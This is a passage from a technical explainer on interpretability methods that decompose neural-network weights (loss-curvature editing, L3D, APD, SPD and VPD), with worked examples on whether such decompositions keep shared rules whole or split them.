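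Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate with precise directions that few other tasks use. They acknowledge that this is speculation and that the flat directions might contain a sophisticated general procedure. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from their employer, Goodfire, compares the result to people's reliance on multiplication tables. It also mentions earlier work that found features for adding numbers in particular ranges. This would be an intermediate case, with several narrow rules together covering addition.

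The results are consistent with all of these possibilities, and also with a single shared adder that ordinary text rarely requires. Arithmetic may also tolerate less disturbance, since one wrong digit makes a sum wrong, while a true-or-false answer can stay correct despite a good deal of noise. To tell a shared adder from a collection of memorised sums, one would have to remove a few directions at a time and see which sums fail, whereas the edit removed directions from six matrices at once. Removing part of a shared adder should cause errors across many sums, but removing the memory of one sum should not affect the others.

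The results for factual recall suggest that frequency matters. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of fact and found that accuracy changed little for common ones, such as a country's largest city. For the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, accuracy fell by 78% relative to the original model. They ordered the facts by a proxy for frequency from an earlier OLMo model, so the order is approximate. Even so, looking up a city and looking up an executive seem equally specific, so the curvature ranking probably doesn't reflect only how general an operation is.

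### Rebuilding the gradient of each input

K-FAC averages over inputs before finding directions, so it can't show which inputs depend on a given direction. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) keeps the inputs separate. Its method, L3D, searches for a set of weight directions such that each input's gradient can be reconstructed from a few of them.

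For each input x, L3D picks another input at random and uses the network's output on it as a reference. It then computes the gradient of the distance between the output on x and this reference with respect to every weight. Weights that cannot affect the output on x have a gradient of zero. The reference comes from a different input because the distance between an output and itself is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero for every weight.

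L3D then trains two linear maps. The first turns a gradient into a short list of scores, one for each weight direction. L3D keeps the largest tenth of the scores across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. The second map turns the remaining scores back into a gradient, and training reduces the relative error between this gradient and the original. The columns of the second map are the weight directions, which Chrisman and colleagues call *subnetworks*. They use Tucker factorisation to keep each subnetwork low-rank within each of the network's weight matrices.

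Christensen and Smith (2025) point out in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* that L3D reconstructs gradients rather than the weights themselves. Its subnetworks therefore need not add up to the original weights, so they are not parameter components in the usual sense. An experimenter can move the weights along a subnetwork and watch the output change, but L3D does not specify how much to subtract to remove the subnetwork.

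Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four toy models. The first, like Elhage and colleagues' model, passed five features through two dimensions. L3D found one subnetwork for each feature, with an error of 19%, which they attribute to interference between features. The second had ten inputs and five hidden units, and had to output fixed linear combinations of its inputs. L3D found one subnetwork for each of the ten inputs, with an error of 6.4%. The coefficients calculated from these subnetworks agreed closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92), even though the subnetworks shared individual weights.

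The third model had 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in a group were always active together. L3D found one subnetwork for each group and left two spare subnetworks unused. This may correctly describe which weights the network needs together, but L3D joined the inputs in a group only because they were active together. Their effects on the output came from random coefficients, so they had nothing else in common. L3D might similarly combine two unrelated computations in a language model if the training text always required both at once.

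The fourth model comes closest to testing a shared rule, because it had to apply the same operation to every input, as in the double-addition experiment. It had to square each of five inputs and send each result to its own output. L3D found a separate subnetwork for each input, even when Chrisman and colleagues varied the number of subnetworks. With only three available, it represented three of the inputs and left out the other two, instead of finding something common to all five.

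This result fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that networks learn the same operation separately for separate inputs and outputs. However, the error with five subnetworks was 32%, and Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of it to keeping only a tenth of the scores, an average of half a subnetwork per input. Such a tight limit discourages describing the network as a shared squaring component with separate input and output connections, so L3D might have missed a shared rule even if training had produced one. No one built a network with a known shared squaring component to check this.

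Moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the outputs it was supposed to affect, even in the squaring model. The steps could be fairly large before other outputs changed noticeably. This was not guaranteed, because the gradient describes only very small steps.

Chrisman and colleagues also tried L3D on one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. With 100 subnetworks, the error was 40%. Among the examples they selected, one subnetwork completes "Once upon" with "a", another follows "Thank" with "you", and a third supplies a second name after "Lily and" or "Anna and". The third subnetwork applies to several names, but they all belong to a single vocabulary.

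### Widely used directions that are not rules

A weight direction that many inputs use does not necessarily implement an abstract rule, and constants are the clearest example. Many layers add a fixed vector, called a *bias*, to their output. Martens and Grosse treat the bias as a set of weights that multiply an extra activation whose value is always 1. Every input uses these weights, and they have high curvature wherever the loss is sensitive to the layer's output, but they apply the same shift to every input. Something similar can happen in a layer without biases. If its activations have a large average, the leading eigenvector of A points roughly along that average, so the highest-ranked direction may respond to a nearly constant signal.

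Chrisman and colleagues leave open whether a decomposition should include circuits that are relevant to every output and act as "scaffolding" for more specific ones. K-FAC ranks such circuits near the top, whereas in L3D they use up part of the limited number of scores kept for each batch.

Frequent content can also rank high without being general. In the story model, the subnetwork that completes the fixed phrase beginning "Once upon" helped rebuild 10.7% of the gradients, compared with 8.0% for the one that supplies a second name, which is a more flexible pattern. The most widely used of the ten selected subnetworks, at 41%, promotes a mix of connecting words such as "and", "with" and "in", and has no obvious single function.

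Word frequency can have a similar effect. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues showed in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) that unequal word frequencies produce unequal gradients and curvature in a linear model. A weight direction may therefore rank high because it promotes a common word. Frequency may also explain why some memorised text survived Merullo and colleagues' edit. The edited 7B model could still continue the opening of the United States Constitution word for word, but it lost the witches' chant from *Macbeth*. A memorised passage that is repeated often may depend on directions with fairly high average curvature.

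Conversely, a rule that the network seldom needs can look like memorised content. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's *utility* as the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength within that task. In its theory, a network of limited width keeps the features with the highest utility. Average curvature also combines frequency and strength, so a feature that applies strongly but rarely may rank no higher than one that applies weakly but often.

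Huang and colleagues confirmed the predicted order of learning in small networks trained on 32 tasks. They then added new tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. In small networks, updates from common tasks kept overwriting what the network had begun to learn about a rare task. A rare rule may therefore be absent from a small model and have low curvature in a large one. However, their small networks gave every task its own input directions, so the experiments do not show whether sharing a rule with a common task could protect a rare task from being overwritten.

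Sharing a rule across vocabularies raises its average curvature, all else being equal, because every vocabulary contributes to the same directions. But high average curvature doesn't show that a rule is shared, since a private rule can also have high curvature if its inputs are common. For example, a private rule for one vocabulary that appears in half of all inputs has 25 times the curvature of an equally strong shared rule for two vocabularies that each appear in 1%. Under K-FAC, the ratio rises to 625 if the activations and gradients involved are active only on those inputs.

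Measuring curvature separately for each vocabulary would be more informative. A direction with curvature 1 on days and 0 on notes has the same average as one with curvature ½ on both, but separate measurements would distinguish them. The experimenter would still have to exclude merged directions such as c₁(a₇ + b₇)ᵀ, which have high curvature on both vocabularies. Ablation-based methods go further and assign each subcomponent a causal importance on every input.

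## Parameter decomposition by ablation: APD, SPD and VPD

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD, January 2025), Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD, June 2025) and adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD, April 2026) train a decomposition by removing pieces of the weights and comparing the output with the original network's. This directly shows what happens when a whole piece is missing, whereas curvature describes the effect of very small changes to the weights. Overlapping teams developed the three methods, and each new method replaced parts of the previous one that were unreliable or needed too much compute.

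### Three aims for a decomposition

In the APD paper, Braun and colleagues set three aims, which the later methods kept:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as few ranks and layers as possible.

Any two of faithfulness, minimality and simplicity are easy to achieve without the third. The whole network, taken as one component, is faithful and minimal but not simple. If each weight is its own component, the components are faithful and simple but not minimal, because each input needs an enormous number of them. A separate small component that gives the right answer for each input would be minimal and simple, but these components need not add up to the network's weights, as faithfulness requires.

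The aims come from the *minimum description length* principle, which says that the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the data. Suppose there are C rank-one components, an input uses k of them, and recording how strongly it uses each one takes α bits. Listing a strength for every component takes Cα bits. Listing only the components in use, with their strengths, takes k(α + log₂C) bits, because identifying one of C components takes log₂C bits. With 10,000 components, 200 in use and 16 bits per strength, the description shrinks from 160,000 bits to about 5,900.

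All three methods also assume that a network's mechanisms add together in weight space, which Braun and colleagues call *parameter linearity*. The assumption held approximately in their toy models, but they leave open whether it holds in larger networks.

### APD and its fixed number of components

An APD component has one entry for each weight in the network, so it can span several layers and have any rank. A single component could therefore hold all seven steps of the rule R for days and notes.

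APD first estimates how much each component P matters on an input x. It calculates the gradient of every output fₒ with respect to the weights and combines these into an *attribution*,

A(x) = √[(1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x)·P)²],

where d is the number of outputs. Each term in the sum predicts how much one output would change if someone removed P, on the assumption that the output changes in a straight line.

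APD then keeps the k components with the largest attributions, adds them together and runs the network with only this sum as its weights. Training reduces the difference between this output and the original network's output. In some experiments, training also matches some hidden activations, because the components could otherwise learn to produce the right output by a different computation. In practice, APD fixes the total number of components kept across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others.

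A further penalty in APD encourages low rank. It sums λᵖ over the singular values λ of each active component's matrices, with p between 0 and 1. If p is ½, two singular values of 1 give a penalty of 2, while a single value of √2 gives only 1.19, although both matrices have the same overall size.

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues identify several weaknesses in this design. Choosing k is difficult because nobody knows in advance how many components a real network uses. APD found the right components in toy models only within a narrow range of settings. Components outside the top k on a given input also receive no training signal from the output, so training cannot easily correct a component that APD wrongly leaves out.

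Attributions can be badly wrong too. Suppose an attention head gives two positions scores of 20 and 0, so almost all its attention goes to the first. Slightly changing the score of 20 barely affects that attention, so the component that supplies the score gets an attribution of about 0.00000004. But removing the component would make both scores 0 and halve the attention on the first position.

The penalty on singular values reduces the size of the components as well as their rank, which conflicts with the requirement that they add up to the original weights. In a toy model of superposition, APD's components came out about 10% too small.

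Finally, every component takes as much memory as the network. If the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights N, the memory grows as N². Braun and colleagues describe this as the worst case and suggest restricting the rank of the components, which SPD does.

### SPD and its learned importances

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents uᵢvᵢᵀ. Unlike the pieces that SVD finds, these may overlap and may outnumber the matrix's rank.

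SPD's rank-one subcomponents take far less memory than full-size components. VPD later decomposed 24 matrices of a language model, which together hold about 28 million weights, starting with 38,912 subcomponents. Storing that many full-size components would take over a trillion values, while the rank-one subcomponents take about 121 million. The drawback is that SPD must split a rule of rank seven into at least seven subcomponents, which someone must then group into a whole component.

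SPD also replaces attributions and the top k with a learned estimate of causal importance. Each subcomponent has its own tiny neural network, which receives the number vᵢ·x, where x is now the vector of activations entering the matrix. It returns an importance gᵢ between 0 and 1. SPD then draws a random number rᵢ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ.

The mask can take any value from gᵢ to 1, so a subcomponent stays intact if gᵢ is 1 and can be partly or completely removed if gᵢ is 0. If the importance gᵢ is 0.95, SPD can remove at most 5% of the subcomponent.

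The masked matrix is W′ = Σᵢ mᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. SPD trains the subcomponents and the importance networks together on four losses. In the table, f(x; W) is the network's output on input x with weights W, D measures the difference between two outputs, N is the number of weights, and L is the number of matrices.

| Loss | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | (1/N) Σ (W − Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ)², summed over all entries of all matrices | Makes the pieces add up to the weights |
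| Random-mask reconstruction | D(f(x; W′), f(x; W)) | Preserves the output when every matrix is masked |
| Layerwise reconstruction | (1/L) Σₗ D(f(x; only matrix l masked), f(x; W)) | Gives a less noisy signal for each matrix |
| Importance | Σᵢ gᵢᵖ, with p > 0 | Pushes every importance towards 0 |

The total loss is the first loss plus a weighted sum of the other three. SPD can average the two reconstruction losses over several random draws, but one draw per training step was enough.

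The importance loss keeps SPD from setting every gᵢ to 1 and removing nothing, while the reconstruction losses keep it from setting every gᵢ to 0. Together they should give a high importance only to the subcomponents needed to produce the output. SPD avoids most of the shrinkage because the importance loss, unlike APD's penalty on singular values, does not directly penalise large subcomponents. In toy models, SPD recovered the expected pieces more accurately than APD and with less tuning.

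### One input through a training step

To see how the losses work together, take case B, where days and notes have separate weights, and keep only one step for each list. Monday and Tuesday have the codes a₁ and a₂, do and re have b₁ and b₂, and all four codes are perpendicular with length one. The weight matrix is

W = a₂a₁ᵀ + b₂b₁ᵀ.

Suppose SPD has already found these two pieces but cannot yet predict when each one matters. With a single matrix, the two reconstruction losses are the same, so we need only one. A training step on the input Monday runs as follows.

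1. The original network maps a₁ to a₂, which is the target for this input.
2. SPD measures how strongly the input activates each piece. The result is 1 for the day piece and 0 for the note piece.
3. The importance networks turn these numbers into importances, say 0.6 for the day piece and 0.3 for the note piece.
4. SPD draws two random numbers, say 0.25 and 0.5. The masks are 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.
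5. The masked network outputs 0.7a₂. Its squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The note piece contributes nothing because it reads a direction perpendicular to a₁.
6. SPD computes the gradients of the losses and updates the pieces and the importance networks.

In the last step, raising the day piece's importance would reduce the error at a rate of 0.45. If p is 1 and the importance loss has weight 0.003, this would increase the weighted importance loss at a rate of only 0.003, so training raises the importance. The note piece has no effect on the error, so only the importance loss affects its importance, which falls. SPD could also reduce the error by making the day piece larger, but then the pieces would no longer add up to W, and the faithfulness loss would increase.

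Over many random draws, the average error is (1 − g)²/3, where g is the importance of the day piece. The error and the penalty balance when g is about 0.9955. When the input is "Monday", the importance of the note piece falls to 0. When the input is "do", the two pieces swap roles.

### Why one joint ablation is not enough

The random masks also help detect components whose effects cancel. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues explain that a simpler test, which sets all the unimportant components to zero at once and checks that the output stays the same, would miss them. If component A raises an output by 5 and component B lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so the test would allow both to have an importance of 0.

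Mechanistic faithfulness requires the output to stay correct under every combination of masks that the importances allow. If A and B both had an importance of 0, their masks could be any pair of numbers between 0 and 1, but the output would be correct only when the two masks were equal. Both components must therefore have an importance of 1, even though removing both would leave the output correct.

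The same requirement prevents a shared rule from passing as two separate ones. In case A, the network stores a single matrix R for both days and notes. But we could describe it with three components:

- R for days
- another R for notes
- a remainder of −R

They add up to R, as they should. On a day, we could keep only the first component and get the right answer, and on a note, only the second. Two vocabulary-specific components that the network does not contain would therefore pass the joint test. But on a day, keeping the first two components together gives 2R, and keeping the first one and the remainder gives zero, so these importances fail the stricter test. To pass, all three components would have to be important on every input, so a decomposition that keeps R as one component needs fewer important components.

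Braun and colleagues gave a more general version of this example, in which one could train a separate expert network for each task and then add a remainder that makes the total equal the original weights. They therefore already required the output to stay the same whichever combination of inactive components was removed, but APD did not train on such combinations directly. It used attributions to find the inactive components and ran the network with all of them removed.

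When a decomposition survives every combination, its explanations can also be combined. If one set of components explains the network's answer for a day and another explains its answer for a note, keeping both sets should preserve both answers. In the false decomposition above, keeping both sets doubles both answers.

### VPD and the search for harmful masks

SPD samples combinations of masks at random because there are far too many to try them all. With 10,000 unimportant subcomponents, a random draw almost always leaves about half of their total intact. It almost never comes close to removing all of them, or all of those with one kind of effect. The average error can therefore be small even if some permitted combination produces a large error. Bushnaq and colleagues found such combinations in decompositions they trained using only random masks.

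VPD therefore adds an *adversarial* loss, which uses the most harmful masks it can find:

max over r of D(f(x; W′(r)), f(x; W)).

Here r contains the numbers that SPD would draw at random. VPD changes them by gradient ascent, taking repeated small steps that increase the error while keeping each number between 0 and 1. The resulting masks can remove only as much of each subcomponent as its importance allows. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and importances to reduce the error under these masks.

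During training, VPD keeps the values of r from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per batch, because restarting the search for every batch would take a lot of compute. To evaluate the finished decomposition, it starts a new search on each batch and takes more steps. Training still uses random masks as well, partly so that VPD does not improve the worst cases by making ordinary ones worse.

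In a run without the adversarial loss, the network performed worse, especially when the values of r were small and the masks removed most of what the importances allowed. This supports the explanation that random draws undersample those cases.

The second change concerns whatever the subcomponents fail to capture. SPD only encourages the pieces to add up to W, so some weights may be missing from the decomposition. VPD puts them in a remainder for each matrix,

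Δ = W − Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ,

so that the total is always exact. It fixes the importance of Δ at 0, which means that the output must survive the removal of Δ like that of any other unimportant piece. A separate penalty keeps its entries small. Otherwise Δ could become a hiding place for computations that the subcomponents do not explain.

VPD also adds a frequency penalty. Let sᵢ be the sum of gᵢᵖ over all n token positions in a batch. The penalty is

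(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ log₂(1 + sᵢ).

It grows slightly faster than sᵢ, to encourage VPD to split a subcomponent that performs unrelated jobs on different inputs.

Finally, VPD uses one transformer to predict every importance together from the activations entering all the matrices. In SPD, each importance network receives only how strongly its own subcomponent responds to the input, but other parts of the language model may also affect whether the output depends on that response. VPD's transformer can also use later tokens, which the language model cannot do when it predicts the next word.

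This adds considerably to the compute required. From the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give, the importance network has about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the matrices it helps decompose. They trained the decomposition on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the language model.

### How well the pieces reproduce a language model

The model that VPD decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters. That count includes the embedding weights, which VPD did not decompose. After training, about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents were still in use, and on average 205 had an importance above 0 at each token position.

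Bushnaq and colleagues tested the decomposition by leaving out Δ and masking the subcomponents in different ways. They measured *cross-entropy*, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. They also asked how much of its original training the language model had needed to reach the same cross-entropy.

| Subcomponents kept | Cross-entropy | Share of original training |
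|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents together are therefore a close but not exact copy of the model. The query and key matrices are each 768 by 768, but VPD used only 512 subcomponents for each. Unless a matrix's rank is 512 or less, some of it must remain in Δ.

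Keeping only the subcomponents identified as important by VPD degrades the model more, raising cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.94. The geometric mean probability of the correct token falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%. The loss seems larger when measured by training, since the original model reached 2.94 after less than an eighth of its training. Late in training, small improvements in cross-entropy can take a lot of computation.

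The low scores at the bottom of the table may not be the most serious. VPD does not train directly on the masks that produced them. Bushnaq and colleagues say adding those masks to the training would make the scores almost perfect, but would not show that the pieces reflect the model's own computations. A decomposition could learn to work with one chosen set of masks and still fail with others.

Transcoders, which replace a layer with a simpler substitute, show how this can happen. In one test, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once. The best transcoders increased cross-entropy by only 0.18 when each received the original model's activations, as in training. When they received activations already altered by earlier transcoders, those trained on the original activations increased it by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD was not always the most accurate method, but its performance depended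 much less on the test conditions. It increased cross-entropy by about 0.32 to 0.42 in both conditions and when only one layer was replaced at a time.

The adversarial results are less encouraging. The search could choose harmful masks only within the limits that the importances set. The table shows the *KL divergence* between the original model's predictions and the masked model's, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

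| Steps in the search for harmful masks | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 from the original. With 160 steps or more, the masked model was therefore much worse than one that ignored the text. The search removed parts of the model only to the extent that VPD had classified them as unimportant, so the decomposition clearly does not meet the strict definition of mechanistic faithfulness.

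### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should survive every possible combination of ablations, because in superposition inactive circuits still add a little noise to the output. Suppose there are 10,000 inactive circuits, and half raise an output by 0.001 while the other half lower it by 0.001, so their effects cancel. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.03, but removing only the circuits that lower it raises it by 5. Under the strict definition, the circuits therefore cannot all be unimportant, even though each one has almost no effect.

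They therefore want the search to find masks that damage many inputs, rather than masks that exploit the noise on one input. To encourage this, they evaluate with the same values of r for every sequence in a batch.

The results in the table come from this version of the test, with 128 sequences of 512 tokens, so noise on a single input cannot explain the collapse. But the search could adjust a separate value for each of the 38,912 subcomponents, so it may still have fitted the masks to that batch. Applying the most harmful masks to new text would test this. Similar damage there would mean the decomposition is at fault, while noise would be a better explanation if the damage largely disappeared.

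Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is necessary, but suggest it would be enough if the ablations researchers are likely to perform rarely produced surprises. For example, someone might remove subcomponents that matter only in texts about biology and expect the model to behave normally elsewhere. This standard is reasonable for editing a model, but it gives less reassurance that a rule is shared. To show that two vocabularies use the same component, a researcher has to trust that an importance near 0 on other inputs means the network does not use the component there. Bushnaq and colleagues think substantially greater robustness is possible, and suggest better methods for finding harmful masks and predicting importance.

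Repeated runs also find pieces that have much in common but are far from identical. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in a run that started from different random values. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions the subcomponents read from, 0.48 for those they write to and 0.28 for the complete rank-one pieces. Before training, the figures were 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. Transcoders that each replace one layer and learn to reproduce its activations scored 0.81.

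Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, disagreement between runs is less of a failure, but a shared component found in one run might not appear in another. A claim that a rule is shared would be more convincing if it held across several runs.

### Newer variants and outside evidence

The reconstruction and robustness figures all come from VPD's developers. Christensen and Smith had earlier applied SPD to a layer of GPT-2 small, but Bushnaq and colleagues note that no one applying SPD had measured whether the output is preserved under harmful masks. VPD's robustness is therefore hard to compare with that of earlier decompositions.

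*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) introduces tPD, which decomposes only the weights needed for a chosen kind of text. On this target text, it searches for harmful masks, much as VPD does. On other text, it always leaves Δ fully in place and masks the subcomponents at random, so Δ can hold everything the target text does not need.

In principle, this could test whether a rule is shared. If the target text applies the rule only to days, a subcomponent that holds a shared rule should also be important when notes appear in the other text, because Δ no longer contains the rule. But tPD doubles the importance penalty on the other text, which could favour subcomponents that seem specific to the target when the weights allow more than one description.

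*Weights Read and Write Features* uses a different kind of reconstruction. For each weight matrix, it approximates the output y = Wx by

ŷ = Σᵢ gᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ,

where gᵢ may depend on the whole text. Matching each matrix's output keeps the pieces closely tied to the activations, but some of that output may have no effect on later layers. The formula also multiplies each piece directly by its importance. By itself, it therefore tests only one set of masks for each input, so a good reconstruction would not establish that the unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination.

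## When ablation-based methods keep a shared rule in one piece

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues claim that VPD avoids feature splitting in theory and in practice. If they are right, the decomposition should not split a rule that the network stores once into many narrow pieces. Their argument holds for some rules but not all. Whether a rule stays whole depends on the activations that enter its weights, and the decomposition can still split a rule that two vocabularies really share into a separate piece for each.

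### The argument against splitting

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. On any input, the output stays the same whichever combination of unimportant components someone removes.
3. If an input uses a mechanism, removing any fragment of that mechanism changes the output.
4. Training penalises every component that is important on an input.

If a method cuts a mechanism into fragments, removing any one of them changes the output. Every fragment must then count as important on every input that uses the mechanism, and each extra fragment adds to the penalty. Giving each input its own full-size copy of the mechanism doesn't help either, because the copies would add up to more than the original weights.

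Methods that decompose activations lack this protection. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues compare dictionaries with SPD under a penalty with an exponent above 1, such as a penalty on squares. A dictionary can split one unit with activity 1 into two with activity ½ each, which lowers the sum of squares from 1 to ½. If SPD splits a needed subcomponent in two, both halves keep an importance of about 1, so the penalty rises from about 1 to about 2.

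The VPD paper illustrates the second premise with a deliberately absurd decomposition. Each data point x gets its own component θₓ, which gives the network's answer on x when it is the only component left. This component has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. One more component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of all the θₓ, has an importance of 0 everywhere. The components add up to the original weights, and each input needs only one of them to reproduce the network's output perfectly. But the result is a lookup table of the training data and contains no information about how the network computes its answers.

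Like the earlier split of R into two copies and a remainder, this decomposition fails when some of the unimportant components stay. For example, a layer that passes on every activation in a plane unchanged has the identity matrix I. If each of 20 directions d, spread evenly over a half-turn, gets its own piece ddᵀ, the pieces add up to 10I, so the remainder must be −9I. For an input along one of these directions, the matching piece alone returns the input exactly. With random masks, however, the other 19 pieces add about 4.5 times the input, and the remainder subtracts 0 to 9 times the input. The output should equal the input, but it can be anywhere from about −3.5 to 5.5 times the input.

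### Fragments that do nothing

The weak premise is that removing any fragment of a mechanism changes the output, which is false if some fragments do nothing on a given input. The calculations below are not from the papers on APD, SPD or VPD, but they require only a single linear layer whose whole output matters.

If every combination of unimportant subcomponents must be removable, each of them has to contribute nothing. A subcomponent is therefore unimportant exactly when the direction it reads is perpendicular to the activation.

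In case A, where the days and notes share the matrix R and its seven codes are perpendicular, each input needs only one of the seven item pieces. No decomposition into rank-one pieces can do better, so the method splits the rule by item, although each piece is still used for both vocabularies. In case B, the method correctly returns two copies, because the pieces for days can be removed when the input is a note, and the pieces for notes can be removed when it is a day.

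A shared rule can be split into one piece per code whenever the codes are linearly independent, even if they are not perpendicular. For example, the codes x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (½, √3/2) are 60 degrees apart. The direction v₁ = (1, −1/√3) has a dot product of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, and v₂ = (0, 2/√3) has a dot product of 0 with x₁ and 1 with x₂. The identity matrix equals x₁v₁ᵀ + x₂v₂ᵀ, so it splits into one piece for each code.

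Having more codes than dimensions can force an ablation-based method to keep a shared rule in one piece. Suppose that n codes lie in d dimensions and any d of them are linearly independent. A piece's reading direction can be perpendicular to at most d − 1 codes, so each piece matters for at least n − d + 1 items. If the codes for the seven days lie around a circle, n is 7 and d is 2, so each piece matters for at least six days.

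We can also calculate how badly a split by item would fail. Suppose each piece writes the layer's output for its own item, and the layer loses no information about the codes. If the pieces add up to the original matrix, they respond to their own codes with an average strength of d/n, where 1 would give the full answer. On the circle this average is two sevenths, so the other pieces can't all be unimportant.

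The same reasoning gives a minimum number of shared pieces. Let P be the space that the activations for days span, and Q the space for notes. A piece that isn't needed for any day contributes nothing in P, and likewise for notes and Q, so only pieces needed for both vocabularies can contribute in the directions that P and Q have in common. If the layer loses no information in those directions, there are at least as many shared pieces as dimensions in common. P and Q have no dimensions in common in case B, and two if days and notes both lie around circles in the same plane.

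### A shared rule that comes apart

P and Q must include everything in the activations, not just the part that the rule reads, and this leaves a serious gap in the argument. Suppose that R reads only the shared codes, but that each activation also carries a private code for the symbol. The activation for Monday is c₁ + a₁ and the activation for do is c₁ + b₁, where all the codes are perpendicular and have length one. This is a plausible arrangement, because a network often needs to remember exactly which symbol it has seen. The piece of R that handles both items can then be written as

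c₂c₁ᵀ = ½c₂(c₁ + a₁ − b₁)ᵀ + ½c₂(c₁ − a₁ + b₁)ᵀ.

| Input | Output of the first piece | Output of the second piece |
|---|---|---|
| Monday (c₁ + a₁) | c₂ | 0 |
| do (c₁ + b₁) | 0 | c₂ |
| Any other day or note | 0 | 0 |

The two pieces add up exactly to the original, and each input still needs only one of them, so the other can be removed. A rule that the network stores once can therefore be split into two vocabulary-specific copies and pass every ablation test. This works because each piece uses the private codes, which R itself ignores, to cancel its response to the other vocabulary.

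Bushnaq and colleagues suggest in the SPD paper that, in an idealised setting, even a tiny importance penalty should make the decomposition they want the best one. In this example, that decomposition would tie for best, since the shared and split descriptions have the same importance loss.

A marker that only identifies the vocabulary does not allow such a split. If every day carries the same marker and every note carries another, then Monday minus *do* is the same vector as Tuesday minus *re*. A reading direction that responds to Monday but not to *do* must also respond to Tuesday or *re*. So splitting the piece would make extra pieces important on other items.

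Testing a third vocabulary could reveal a false split. Suppose the network translates colours into the same shared codes, but the text used for the decomposition contained no colours. The activation for the first colour is c₁ plus a new private code, so both pieces respond at half strength and the network needs both. If days and notes had separate codes and separate copies, as in case B, a colour that used the copy for days would not need the copy for notes.

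### Five features in a plane

The SPD paper includes an experiment in which a rule should stay whole. Bushnaq and colleagues started from the toy model of superposition, which passes five features through two dimensions, and inserted an identity matrix in the middle:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b).

The matrix W compresses the five features into a plane, the identity matrix I copies the result unchanged, and Wᵀ expands it again. Copying is about the simplest shared rule there is.

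SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix. It used five for W, one for each feature, and two for I, and the rest had negligible size. In a larger version with 40 features and ten dimensions, it again found one piece of W for each feature and split the identity into ten pieces. APD failed to find the expected pieces in these models.

The calculation above predicts the difference between the two matrices. The five features enter W as separate, perpendicular coordinates, so W can split by feature. They enter I as five codes in a plane, so each piece of I must be important for at least four of the five features. Splitting I into more than two pieces would only increase the importance loss.

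If the same plane held just two features at right angles, the matrix would still be the identity, with rank two, and SPD could still use two pieces. But each piece could now read one feature and be removable when only the other was present, so its importance would be specific to one feature instead of nearly always on. The hidden-identity result thus confirms the argument where codes are crowded together, but it does not show that SPD would keep a copying rule whole for any set of codes.

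Bushnaq and colleagues suggest also inserting an identity matrix into a language model to check whether a decomposition recovers it as a single high-rank component. An experimenter could extend this check by inserting a shared rule whose inputs also carry private codes, which would show whether training produces the false split described above.

### One output matrix and two answers

On another toy model, APD and SPD give decompositions that differ in exactly this kind of splitting. Braun and colleagues built a network with 100 inputs, of which only a few are active at a time. For each input xᵢ it must output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). Fixed random vectors represent the inputs in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, which carries xᵢ straight to the output. A single layer of 50 neurons has to supply the ReLU terms. They called the task *compressed computation* because it has twice as many ReLU functions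 as neurons.

The layer has an input matrix, which reads the residual stream, and an output matrix, which writes the neurons' results back. Braun and colleagues trained APD with 130 components, because some always stop being used during training. They found one component for each of the 100 inputs, and each included its own part of both matrices. When they removed half of the components but kept those for the active inputs, the error rose only a little, and it rose much more when they removed those too. But some components also handled part of a second input, so removing them raised the error whenever that second input was active.

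SPD's result for the input matrix matched APD's, with 100 subcomponents, but SPD split the output matrix into only 50. Many of these were important whichever input was active, so Bushnaq and colleagues interpret them as a single block of rank 50. They had not known in advance which answer to expect, but they now believe APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k, the number of components it keeps.

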